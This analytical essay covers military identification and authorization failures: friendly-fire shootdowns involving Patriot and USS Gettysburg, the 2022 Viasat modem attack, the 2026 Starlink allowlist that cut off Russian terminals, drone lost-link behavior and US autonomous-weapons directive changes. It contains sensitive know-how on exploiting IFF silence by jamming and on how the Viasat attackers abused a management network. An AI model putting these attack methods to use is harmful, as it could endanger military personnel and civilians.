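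In 2003, Patriot operation was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced a sky full of friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine missiles and shot down two aircraft, both of them friendly. The panel wanted operators to have more control, but they need practice and information to use it well. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that operators had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft after twelve years of focusing on ballistic missiles. The panel also found that the links between Patriot and other air defense systems were far too poor for them to share a common picture.

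### USS Gettysburg

In the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, the missing identification came from a fault on the shooter's side. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the ships that night. The cruiser's crew mistook F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired two missiles at them within about a minute. The first destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

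The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. According to the passages quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways. The display sometimes showed stale data and sometimes left out replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. Other sources of identification were also impaired. Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been getting worse for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The radar plane overhead had radar trouble, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter.

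The Washington Times (2025) reported that the shift had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know the IFF was malfunctioning. The ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly." Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A known outage would have been less dangerous. Operators who trust a broken IFF see a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, whereas knowing about the failure would give them a reason to disregard the missing reply and look for other evidence.

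The equipment's share of the blame is debatable. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), doesn't mention IFF. It blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a failure on the cruiser to challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation also found that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. After the first report of firing, the group's watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, even though someone had said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

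But the IFF fault was real, and it wasn't confined to this cruiser. A Navy officer told reporters that the same problem had turned up "across the board," and another said the service had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting the ships' Aegis combat system. The faulty equipment made the mistake easy, and a better-trained crew might have caught it.

### Three F-15s in 2026

In another friendly-fire incident, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that the incident happened during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that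 at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said that Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. That would fit a rule under which an unidentified aircraft counts as an enemy. But no investigation appears to have been published, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone interrogated the F-15s or whether they replied, so the incident can't yet be counted as an IFF failure.

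### What an enemy could do with silence

No enemy is known to have caused any of these identification failures. The British board ruled out external damage to the Tornado's IFF, the Patriot battery's missing equipment was still in transit, and the Navy traced the Gettysburg's IFF problem to software. The Houthis made the cruiser's crew expect missiles, but they didn't have to interfere with its IFF.

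An enemy could try to cause the same failures by jamming the replies, cutting the links that deliver new codes, or disrupting the network that shows where friendly aircraft are. Crude jamming might be noticed, since a crew that sees every friendly aircraft stop replying at once should suspect an equipment fault or an attack. Intermittent failures like those on the Gettysburg would be harder to recognize as an attack.

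If defenders shoot at silent aircraft by default, an enemy that jams the replies can make them shoot down their own aircraft. After a loss or two, commanders would probably keep their aircraft away from their own missiles or tell the missile crews to hold fire, and either would help the enemy. If the default is already to hold fire, the enemy can jam the replies and send its own aircraft in among the returning friendly ones. Similar confusion, without any jamming, may have helped the drone that killed American troops in January 2024 at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that the defenders may have taken it for an American drone coming home.

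A crew can reduce the risk of mistaking a silent friendly aircraft for an enemy by regularly interrogating an aircraft they already know is friendly. If that aircraft also fails to reply, they have reason to stop treating silence as a sign of an enemy until they find the cause. The Defense Science Board recommended another protection, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor lets a crew judge an aircraft partly by where it flies, which gives a pilot some protection even if his transponder has failed without his knowing. However, an enemy who learns the corridor's location can use it too.

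## Satellite access in Ukraine: Viasat in 2022 and Starlink in 2026

Whoever controls a satellite network can cut off thousands of users at once, while a Patriot crew judges one silent aircraft at a time. This has happened twice in the war in Ukraine. On the morning of the Russian invasion in February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network across Europe. In 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using without permission. Neither network issued permits for AI systems, but the Russian loss of access is a rare chance to see what an army does when a distant operator stops accepting its equipment.

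### The modems of 24 February 2022

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to homes and businesses in Europe. In 2022 the American company Viasat owned it, and a subsidiary of the French operator Eutelsat ran its ground equipment. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, the attack began at 03:02 UTC (05:02 in Kyiv), when modems in Ukraine started flooding the network with malicious traffic. As engineers forced those modems offline, others took their place. Over 45 minutes from about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of ordinary modems across Europe dropped off the network and did not try to reconnect.

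The attackers entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in to an internal network from outside. They then reached the part of the network that engineers use to manage the modems, and sent a legitimate kind of management command to many modems at once. The command overwrote data that the modems needed to get online.

An operator can't send a technician to every rooftop when a setting changes, so it controls the modems remotely through a central management network. The modems accept commands from that network whether an engineer or an intruder issues them, so anyone who controls it can disable every modem about as fast as the operator could update them. The attackers in effect forged the operator's authority and used it to deny service to everyone else.

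The attack also made repair harder, because a modem that couldn't join the network couldn't receive a fix through it. A factory reset would restore the modems, and some customers received an update over the air, but Viasat found it quicker to send many others a new modem. The network was stable again within several days, but when Viasat published its account in March, it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements and was still sending more.

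The public account of the Viasat attack has gaps. Aerospace America noted that much of what outsiders know comes from Viasat's overview, a Johns Hopkins University study and a Spanish researcher's examination of a single modem. Britain, the European Union and the United States attributed the attack to Russia, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

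The most disputed part of the Viasat attack is its effect on Ukrainian command. The attack disabled most of the active modems in Ukraine. Viasat said that the government users it managed directly were unaffected, but Ukrainian military and police units also used the KA-SAT network, according to The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN*. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters of a huge loss in communications at the very start of the war. Many people took this to mean that the army had lost touch with its units. That September, Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a reserve, so the loss had done much less harm to military communications than people had assumed.

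The later version fits the events better, although an official has reasons to play down a wartime failure. Ukrainian forces put up an organized defense of Kyiv in the days after the attack, which would have been hard if their main means of command had failed. The reserve link would have mattered far more if Russia had cut the landlines on the same morning.

The damage spread beyond Ukraine. In Germany, more than 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts lost their remote monitoring. They kept generating electricity because each turbine's controller can run it without instructions, but their owners could not see faults or restart turbines remotely. The manufacturer, Enercon, did not report that more than 95 percent were back online until April. If the turbines had needed fresh permission from a control room every hour, Germany would have lost their output as well as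 the monitoring.

### Era phones

Russian forces also had trouble with Era, an encrypted phone system that their military introduced in 2021 and that depended on mobile networks run by others. In March 2022, Ukrainian military intelligence released a recording of a call in which a Russian security officer near Kharkiv reported the death of a general, Vitaly Gerasimov. The officer was using an ordinary phone with a local SIM card. Christo Grozev of the investigative group Bellingcat explained that Era phones needed 3G or 4G service, and that Russian forces had destroyed many of the cell towers around Kharkiv and replaced others with interception equipment.

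This evidence is thin because one side in the war released the recording, and a single call can't show how many Era phones failed. Still, if Grozev is right, the officer lost his secure phone and reported over an open line instead, where the Ukrainians heard him. Cutting people off from a protected channel may expose their messages without stopping them.

### One operator for a whole front

Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, uses thousands of satellites in low orbit. It became a critical part of Ukraine's infrastructure after Russian strikes degraded the country's ground networks, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The terminals are small, fast and hard to jam. Ukrainian troops use them to direct drones, gather intelligence and talk to headquarters from places with no other secure network.

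On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, attributed the outage to a failure of the internal software running the core network. Robert Brovdi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink was down along the entire front and that crews were flying combat missions without the usual video feeds. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that commanding units through internet services was a huge risk.

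The fighting continued, but commanders could see much less of it. The outage was short, and Russian units with smuggled terminals presumably lost service too, so neither side was well placed to exploit it. An outage that hit only Ukraine, at a time Russia chose, would have been much more dangerous.

SpaceX can also refuse service. In September 2022, Ukraine asked it to activate Starlink around Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has acknowledged that he declined because he didn't want the company to be complicit in a major act of war. In early 2026, Russia lost access to Starlink. Small Wars Journal describes commercial satellite access as "governed—not guaranteed," and a military that rents an AI model from a private supplier depends on that supplier in the same way.

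### From a speed limit to an allowlist

SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men (Kolomychenko, 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*). The troops used them for internet access at the front and to relay drone video.

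In late 2025, Russian developers began mounting Starlink terminals on drones, which let operators steer them in real time, and jamming did little to stop them. One of these drones was the Molniya, a cheap model made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 kilometers. The Institute for the Study of War is a Washington think tank that maps the war from geolocated footage. Its *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) connects the terminals with a wave of strikes in January 2026 on trucks, trains and other traffic up to 100 kilometers behind the front.

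SpaceX's first measure, at the end of January, was a speed limit above which terminals lost their connection. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* puts the limit at roughly 75 to 90 kilometers an hour, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones that carried terminals. SpaceX could enforce this without knowing who owned a terminal, so the limit also applied to fast Ukrainian drones carrying terminals and had no effect on terminals in Russian trenches.

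To cut off smuggled terminals in the trenches, Ukraine set up an **allowlist**, a list of the only terminals that SpaceX would still serve in the country. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed on 2 February that the cabinet had approved it, according to Online.ua's *Verification of Starlink terminals has begun in Ukraine*. The Ukrainians had to identify only their own terminals so that SpaceX could refuse the rest, whereas a blocklist would have required someone to identify every smuggled one.

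Sources disagree on when the Russians lost service. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research center OSW, gives 5 February. They are probably dating different steps, with early restrictions in force by about 1 February and the general shutdown of unregistered terminals on the 4th or 5th. Ukrainian businesses couldn't apply online until 3 February. On the morning of the 4th, Fedorov was still appealing to commanders to submit their terminal numbers, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov calls on commanders to verify their Starlink terminals* (2026). Most of the Russian complaints came over the next two days.

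Registration was simple in principle. In *Countering russian drones*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine told owners to find the terminal's identifying numbers and, if they had one, their Starlink account number. Communications officers entered their units' details in DELTA, a military information system. Businesses applied through the government portal Diia, and private citizens went to a public service center. Soldiers could register terminals they had bought themselves without handing them over to their unit, which was sensible because the army depended on private purchases.

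Approval took up to 48 hours, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*, and the ministry was still building a way to submit details in real time. Fedorov said the list was updated once a day. A unit that lost its terminal to artillery might therefore wait two days before an unregistered replacement worked.

Some Ukrainian units also lost service. According to The War Zone, a soldier told Politico that military terminals in some places had stopped working because nobody had registered them yet. As with the aircraft that didn't reply, the system couldn't distinguish an unidentified friend from an enemy. But a wrong refusal here disconnected a unit for a day or two rather than directly killing its members, and Ukraine could reduce such mistakes by telling its own people what to do. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defense ministry's adviser on the matter,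 said that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had managed to register and that the cut-off had caused no serious problems. He helped run the program, so he isn't a neutral source, but no reports of widespread Ukrainian outages contradict him.

Russia tried to get onto the list. Ukraine's counterintelligence service reported detaining people whom Russia had allegedly recruited to register terminals in their own names. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian analyst, doubted that this would help Russia for long. He told Kitachayev (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?*, that SpaceX can see where a terminal is and can block one that turns up on the Russian side of the front. An intruder could also attack the list itself by deleting a Ukrainian brigade's terminals, and SpaceX's next update would then cut the brigade off. There is no public sign that anyone has done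 this.

### Claims of paralysis

The Ukrainian government's Stratcom Centre, which handles wartime messaging, announced on 5 February that Russian command at the front was "virtually paralyzed" and that assaults had stopped. Beskrestnov called the situation a disaster for the Russians. A pro-Ukrainian partisan group claimed that friendly fire had killed a Russian assault group of twelve because the units had no information about each other. The War Zone couldn't verify the claim.

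All of these people had a reason to exaggerate, but Russian supporters of the war also complained. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and broadcasting executive, wrote of "a hellish mess." The military blog Colonelcassad acknowledged that nothing comparable was available, and soldiers appeared on video asking for donations to buy radio equipment. These complaints are more credible because they embarrassed their own side, though many of the bloggers had long been angry at the defense ministry and may have overstated the damage too.

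The ministry maintained that its drones still worked and that the disruption was limited. In early March, Russian television showed a servicewoman assuring President Putin that special communications were "functioning excellently." This isn't a credible description of the front. Moscow had claimed all along that its soldiers didn't use Starlink, so it could hardly admit that losing the service had hurt them.

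Russian advances were also inconsistent with a collapse of command along the entire front. According to OSW's review of the week to 10 February, Russian forces took villages southeast of Sloviansk, the town of Shakhove and more of Kostiantynivka, and were regaining neighborhoods in Kupiansk. Ilya Abishev, a military analyst with the BBC's Russian service, told Kitachayev that the cut-off hit mobile infantry and drone teams hardest. Command posts farther back could use cables or fixed satellite dishes.

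### Square kilometers

Ukraine began to gain ground in the southeast within days of the cut-off, and most attempts to measure the cut-off's effect rely on maps of those gains. In *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026), AFP used data from the Institute for the Study of War to calculate that Ukraine recaptured 201 square kilometers between 11 and 15 February, almost as much as Russia had taken in all of December.

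Part of the reported 201-square-kilometer gain may have been a correction to the map. Kyiv and independent analysts had considered only 72 of those square kilometers Russian-held, and Moscow had merely claimed the other 129. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Gwara Media's *AFP says Ukraine made fasted gains since 2023 last week* laughed at the news because his side had held some of the supposedly liberated settlements for two months. The Ukrainian mapping project DeepState marked the contested territory as a gray zone that neither army controlled.

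News reports widely cited a declassified US intelligence assessment that Ukraine had regained nearly 400 square kilometers after the terminals lost service. The figure comes from a quarterly report to Congress by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees US spending related to the war. The report gives about 400 square kilometers as Ukraine's gains for the whole period from January to March. It also cites the judgment of the Defense Intelligence Agency and US European Command that the loss of Starlink left Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded."

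This is better evidence than the Ukrainian announcements, because the agencies have their own intelligence and less reason to boast. But the report doesn't estimate how much of the land Ukraine would have retaken anyway. It also includes the agency's assessment, supplied on 25 March, that Russia "almost certainly retains a more effective" command system than Ukraine. If that was true seven weeks after the cut-off, Russia had either restored much of what it lost or depended on Starlink less than the Ukrainian claims implied.

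By 12 August, Ukraine claimed to have liberated 745 square kilometers in the whole operation. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 12, 2026* gives about 627 and says its method probably undercounts.

### What else was going wrong for Russia

The Ukrainian operation started on 29 January, before SpaceX disconnected anyone. President Zelensky said it started even earlier, about a month before the Starlink decision, according to Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory*. The cut-off can therefore explain how well the attack went, but not why Ukraine launched it.

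The Institute for the Study of War lists five likely reasons for that success, without ranking them: the Starlink cut-off, better operational planning, a campaign against Russian air defenses, deeper strikes on supply lines, and Ukraine's superiority in small drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s quiet counteroffensive took 745 square km. Russia’s dead Starlink is how* (2026) gives the cut-off special importance because it happened all at once, just as Ukrainian armor was starting to move. Tanks had become rare in this war because small drones find and destroy them so easily, but for a few weeks the Ukrainians could risk using them again.

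Russia's advance was also slowing before February. It peaked at around 600 square kilometers in November 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026). If AFP's comparison is right, it had fallen to little more than 200 in December, while the smuggled terminals were still working. The loss of Starlink therefore can't explain the whole difference between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

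On 10 February the Russian internet regulator made matters worse for Russian troops by slowing Telegram, as it had already done in 2025. Many units used the messaging app to send coordinates, share drone video and warn air defense crews. Starlink had also given soldiers a way around the internet blocks inside Russia, as Abishev pointed out, so each loss made the other worse. Kolomychenko reported that the authorities agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, but they had made no other concession by late February.

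The order of events helps a little to separate these causes. Ukrainian troops attacked in eastern Zaporizhzhia on 8 and 9 February, after the terminals lost service but before the new Telegram slowdown. Russian momentum in that sector had practically stopped by the 8th, according to NV's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted*. So the new slowdown can't explain the first Ukrainian successes, although it may have prolonged them. The Institute for the Study of War's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 11, 2026* (2026) describes the counterattacks as localized, opportunistic and likely meant to exploit both disruptions.

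### How long it lasted

Russian units went back to older equipment, including ordinary military radios and fiber-optic cable laid behind the lines, and linked forward positions through chains of Wi-Fi relays. These substitutes were slower and often easier to jam or find. Ukrainian drone crews hunted the soldiers who climbed to install the antennas.

By 9 February, days after the shutdown, Beskrestnov was reporting that Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. They used the Yamal and Express satellites, which orbit much higher than Starlink's. The signal takes longer to arrive, and the antennas are bigger and need more power, so the terminals suit a headquarters better than an assault group. For drones, the Russians made more use of mesh networks, in which each aircraft relays the others' signals.

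Long-range drone strikes were harder to restore. In late February the Institute for the Study of War judged that the cut-off was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at extended ranges. The institute expected strikes closer to the front to continue, partly because Russian forces could also use other weapons, such as glide bombs. The allowlist did not affect drones that were steered by fiber-optic cable or flew a fixed route without a communications link.

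Stupak estimated in March that Ukraine had about three months, possibly longer, before Russia deployed a technical solution on a large scale. His estimate seems to have been roughly right. Russia began launching its own low-orbit communications satellites, called Rassvet, in late March, and its forces were reportedly using them for precise drone strikes by mid-August, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 15, 2026* (2026). Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian troops met more resistance as the Russians gradually restored command and control through the summer.

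The evidence suggests that the loss of Starlink had a serious but local effect. In parts of the southeast, Russian assaults probably stopped for several days, and front-line units there had poor communications for weeks. The loss then made Russian operations slower and less precise for perhaps three to six months. It never stopped the Russian army as a whole, which kept attacking elsewhere during the week its terminals lost service.

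By the time Russia's replacement communications worked well, Ukraine had advanced through the gaps and still held most of the ground it had taken. Ukraine could do this because its troops were already on the move when the terminals failed. If it had spent those weeks preparing an offensive, Russia might have had its new equipment in place before the offensive began.

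## Uncrewed weapons under jamming

When an armed drone loses its Starlink connection or an enemy jams its radio, its operator can no longer steer it, approve its attack or call it back. The drone then follows its lost-link behavior, which its designers or operators programmed in advance. That behavior largely determines whether jamming can save the target and whether the drone might hit something nobody chose.

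### Five things a drone can do without its operator

| Lost-link behavior | Does the strike go ahead? | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter (circle and wait for the link) | No, so this is fail-closed | Time, until the drone runs low on fuel |
| Return to base | No, fail-closed | The target survives this flight |
| Land where it is | No, fail-closed | The target survives, and the enemy may capture the drone |
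| Continue to a target the operator has approved | Yes, on authority given earlier | Nobody can call off the strike |
| Select a new target | Yes, usually fail-open | An unsupervised weapon that may hit the wrong thing |

Designers can combine responses to a lost link, for example by having a drone circle for five minutes and then fly home. The drone can only fly home if it can still determine its position, and an enemy who jams its link may be jamming satellite navigation too.

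Continuing to an approved target is the hardest behavior to classify. If the operator's choice of target was the authorization check, the drone had already passed it when the link failed. The jammer has only removed the chance to cancel, which an artillery shell never offers once fired. But if the commander also wanted a final confirmation just before impact, a drone that attacks without it has failed open. The danger depends largely on how long the drone takes to strike. Little usually changes around a parked truck in twenty seconds, but in two hours the soldiers may leave and civilians may move in.

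A commander might also approve a class of targets in advance, such as any air-defense radar in a certain area. A drone that then finds and attacks a radar by itself acts under something like the authority Eisenhower gave his generals in case they couldn't reach him, except that the generals could have considered whether the instructions still made sense.

### The American rule, and a missing sentence

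The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) distinguished autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which should attack only targets an operator has selected. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and attack any target that an authorized operator hadn't already selected.

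The rule allowed the first four behaviors in the table and excluded the fifth. It did not cover weapons that were autonomous from the start. Most of those needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before they entered service, so the Pentagon could still have approved a drone that hunted for its own targets after losing its link. The rule prevented such a drone from entering service as an ordinary remote-controlled weapon.

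The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text and dropped the sentence about lost communications. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the policy, described the revision as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements," according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's news article, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, doesn't mention the deletion in his paragraph-by-paragraph notes on the new one, *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), although he had said he would comment only on the most significant changes.

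Other parts of the 2023 text have much the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode intended to make it operate as an autonomous weapon. A drone programmed to select and attack targets by itself when its link fails has such a mode, so it must go through the review. The new text also defines the "specific target group" that an operator may select, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A jammed drone may therefore pursue the formation its operator picked, but if it attacks other tanks of the same model, it is selecting targets by itself.

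A small wording change in 2023 made U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 stricter about weapons that can't complete an attack as the commander intended. The 2012 version required such a weapon to stop or "seek" further input from an operator before continuing, while the 2023 version requires it to stop or "obtain" that input. A jammed weapon can seek input but can't obtain it, so it now has to stop. The rule applies only if the attack has gone outside the limits the commander had in mind, such as a time or an area. Losing the link doesn't trigger the rule unless the commander made a working link one of those limits.

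The deletion still matters in one case, when jamming confuses the software of a drone that officially has no autonomous mode and the drone drifts onto a new target. The 2012 rule explicitly required designers to prevent this drift, while the 2023 text gives them only a general duty to minimize failures. The 2023 definition of failure includes jamming, and the text adds that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The Pentagon evidently did not want weapons that avoid mistakes by not engaging targets whenever someone jams them.

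The 2023 text also waives senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, or that defend bases from another location. Scharre points out that under the old rule, people next to the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A remote supervisor needs a communications link to shut it down. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene even during a failure, and it counts jamming as a cause of failure. A strict reading would therefore require the weapon to stop when its supervisor can't reach it. It isn't clear that designers read it this way.

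### The update that President Trump ordered

*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 5 June 2026 from President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards. Searches of the news up to early December found no new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the text without publishing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can't tell whether the rule on lost communications has come back.

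Analysts disagree about how much the update should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, a broken link between two computers at a headquarters could raise the same question as a jammed link to a drone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors a more modest revision.

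The Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these weapons. A new four-star command for uncrewed systems is supposed to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's mission includes building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

### How jamming moves decisions onto the drone

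A small attack drone is often easiest to jam at the end of its flight. Its operator steers by watching video from its camera. As the drone dives, hills and buildings come between it and the operator's antenna, and it gets closer to any jammer protecting the target. The operator can therefore lose the link in the last few seconds.

One of the two main ways Ukrainian and Russian forces have responded to jamming is fiber-optic control. The drone unspools a thin glass cable that carries the video and steering commands, so radio jammers can't block them and the operator stays in control until impact. But the drone has to carry the cable and can fly only as far as it reaches, and the cable can snag or break. Directive 3000.09 may not apply to such a drone if the operator steers it by hand all the way, because both versions of the directive exclude munitions that an operator guides manually and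 give wire-guided ones as an example.

The other response is terminal guidance. The operator marks a target while the link works, and software on the drone then tracks the target and steers the last stretch. Under the American definitions this is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. A jammer near the target can't stop the attack, but the operator can't cancel it once the link is lost.

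Letting software guide a drone through its last seconds of flight can be attractive under jamming even if the software often fails. Suppose that a jammer gives the control link a 10 percent chance of failing in each of the last ten seconds before impact, and that the drone misses if the link fails. The link survives all ten seconds about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). Software that takes over for those ten seconds and stays on the target 70 percent of the time would double the number of hits.

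These numbers are invented. Real hit rates are hard to establish because the units that fly the drones or the companies that sell them usually report the results, and they can choose which flights to count. The Starlink outage of 2025 and the Russian cut-off of 2026 are better evidence of why armies want drones that don't need a radio link.

Fiber-optic drones show that jamming doesn't have to lead to autonomy, but cable doesn't suit every mission, and terminal guidance can turn into target selection. For example, to keep a drone from losing track when a vehicle disappears behind smoke, a programmer might have the software lock onto the nearest similar-looking vehicle. This lets the drone select a new target in the place where its operator is least likely to be able to stop it.

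Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls lost communications the strongest operational argument for taking humans out of the immediate decision. It also thinks an unintended attack is most likely then, because nobody can recall the weapon. The group is particularly concerned about modern AI, because a trained model can fail without warning when conditions change. Its example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. By contrast, engineers can trace why an older system such as Patriot fired, because they wrote its rules. Those rules can also be badly wrong, as the shot that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003 showed. But the Patriot crew had about a minute in which it could have held fire, while a jammed drone has no crew to do so.

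### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. The document isn't public, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. According to a new chapter on the future, the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." The chapter also describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates an action to ones in which AI initiates it and a human monitors.

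If a human has to start each attack, jamming the link to the weapons prevents new attacks. But if AI starts the attacks while a human watches, jamming removes only the human, and the attacks continue unless someone has programmed the system to stop. A military worried about paralysis therefore has a reason to let AI start attacks under human supervision, and its enemy may then have less reason to jam. The drawback is that any jamming that does happen leaves the weapons unsupervised.

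The sentence about completely autonomous systems is a forecast and doesn't authorize anyone to build them. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But the forecast shows that military planners are leaning toward such systems, and the directive would not stop them because, as Horowitz told reporters in 2023, it doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

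### The case for a legal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defenses that must react at once, such as those against incoming missiles. The group argues that Congress should act soon, because rules are harder to impose once the weapons are in service and units depend on them.

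The main reason to prefer a law is that the Pentagon can change its own policy at any time. It dropped the sentence on lost communications in 2023 with hardly any public discussion. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases, and since 2023 a single reviewing official has been able to request a waiver. Congress has paid some attention to these waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, covers a provision on notification of waivers under the directive.

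Some evidence also suggests that softer guidance doesn't always reach the people who build the weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four of them said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, which carries less weight than a directive, so the survey doesn't show that anyone ignores Directive 3000.09.

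A five-second minimum decision time is a reasonable safeguard against operators who approve everything too fast, but it doesn't help when jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon. Congress would have to decide how to treat the lack of an answer. If it counts as a refusal, a jammer can stop every weapon the law covers. If the weapon may fire after five seconds without an answer, the operator has played no part in the decision. Commanders could settle this themselves under the waiver, but they would be most tempted to use it when the jamming was worst.

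### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A jammed link often comes and goes. In the Modern War Institute essay about the loitering munition, Burak Oktenli asks what should happen when the munition has lost its permission to attack because its link and sensors were unreliable, and then the link returns for a moment or the camera holds a target for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission as soon as the readings look good, the enemy can control when the munition may attack by switching the jammer off and on. For instance, an enemy could jam until the munition was looking at a decoy and then stop.

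Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. To get a permission back, it might need good readings for some minimum time, agreement from an independent sensor, new approval from its operator, or a combination of these. Thermostats use the same idea, called hysteresis. A heater that turns on at 19 degrees and off at 21 doesn't switch every few seconds, as it might if both happened at 20.

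A short-range defense facing a mass of incoming missiles can't wait long, but a munition flying near civilians can, so he doesn't propose one waiting time for every weapon. He wants designers to write down, for each kind of action, the conditions that must be met before the weapon may take it. Lawyers and commanders could then examine those conditions before the weapon is deployed.

He also wants to tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the operator approved an attack on one truck and the camera then loses it, the approval should lapse and not pass to the next vehicle the camera finds. This would prevent the error described above, in which smoke was involved, and it seems the most useful part of the proposal because it has no drawback when the tracking works.

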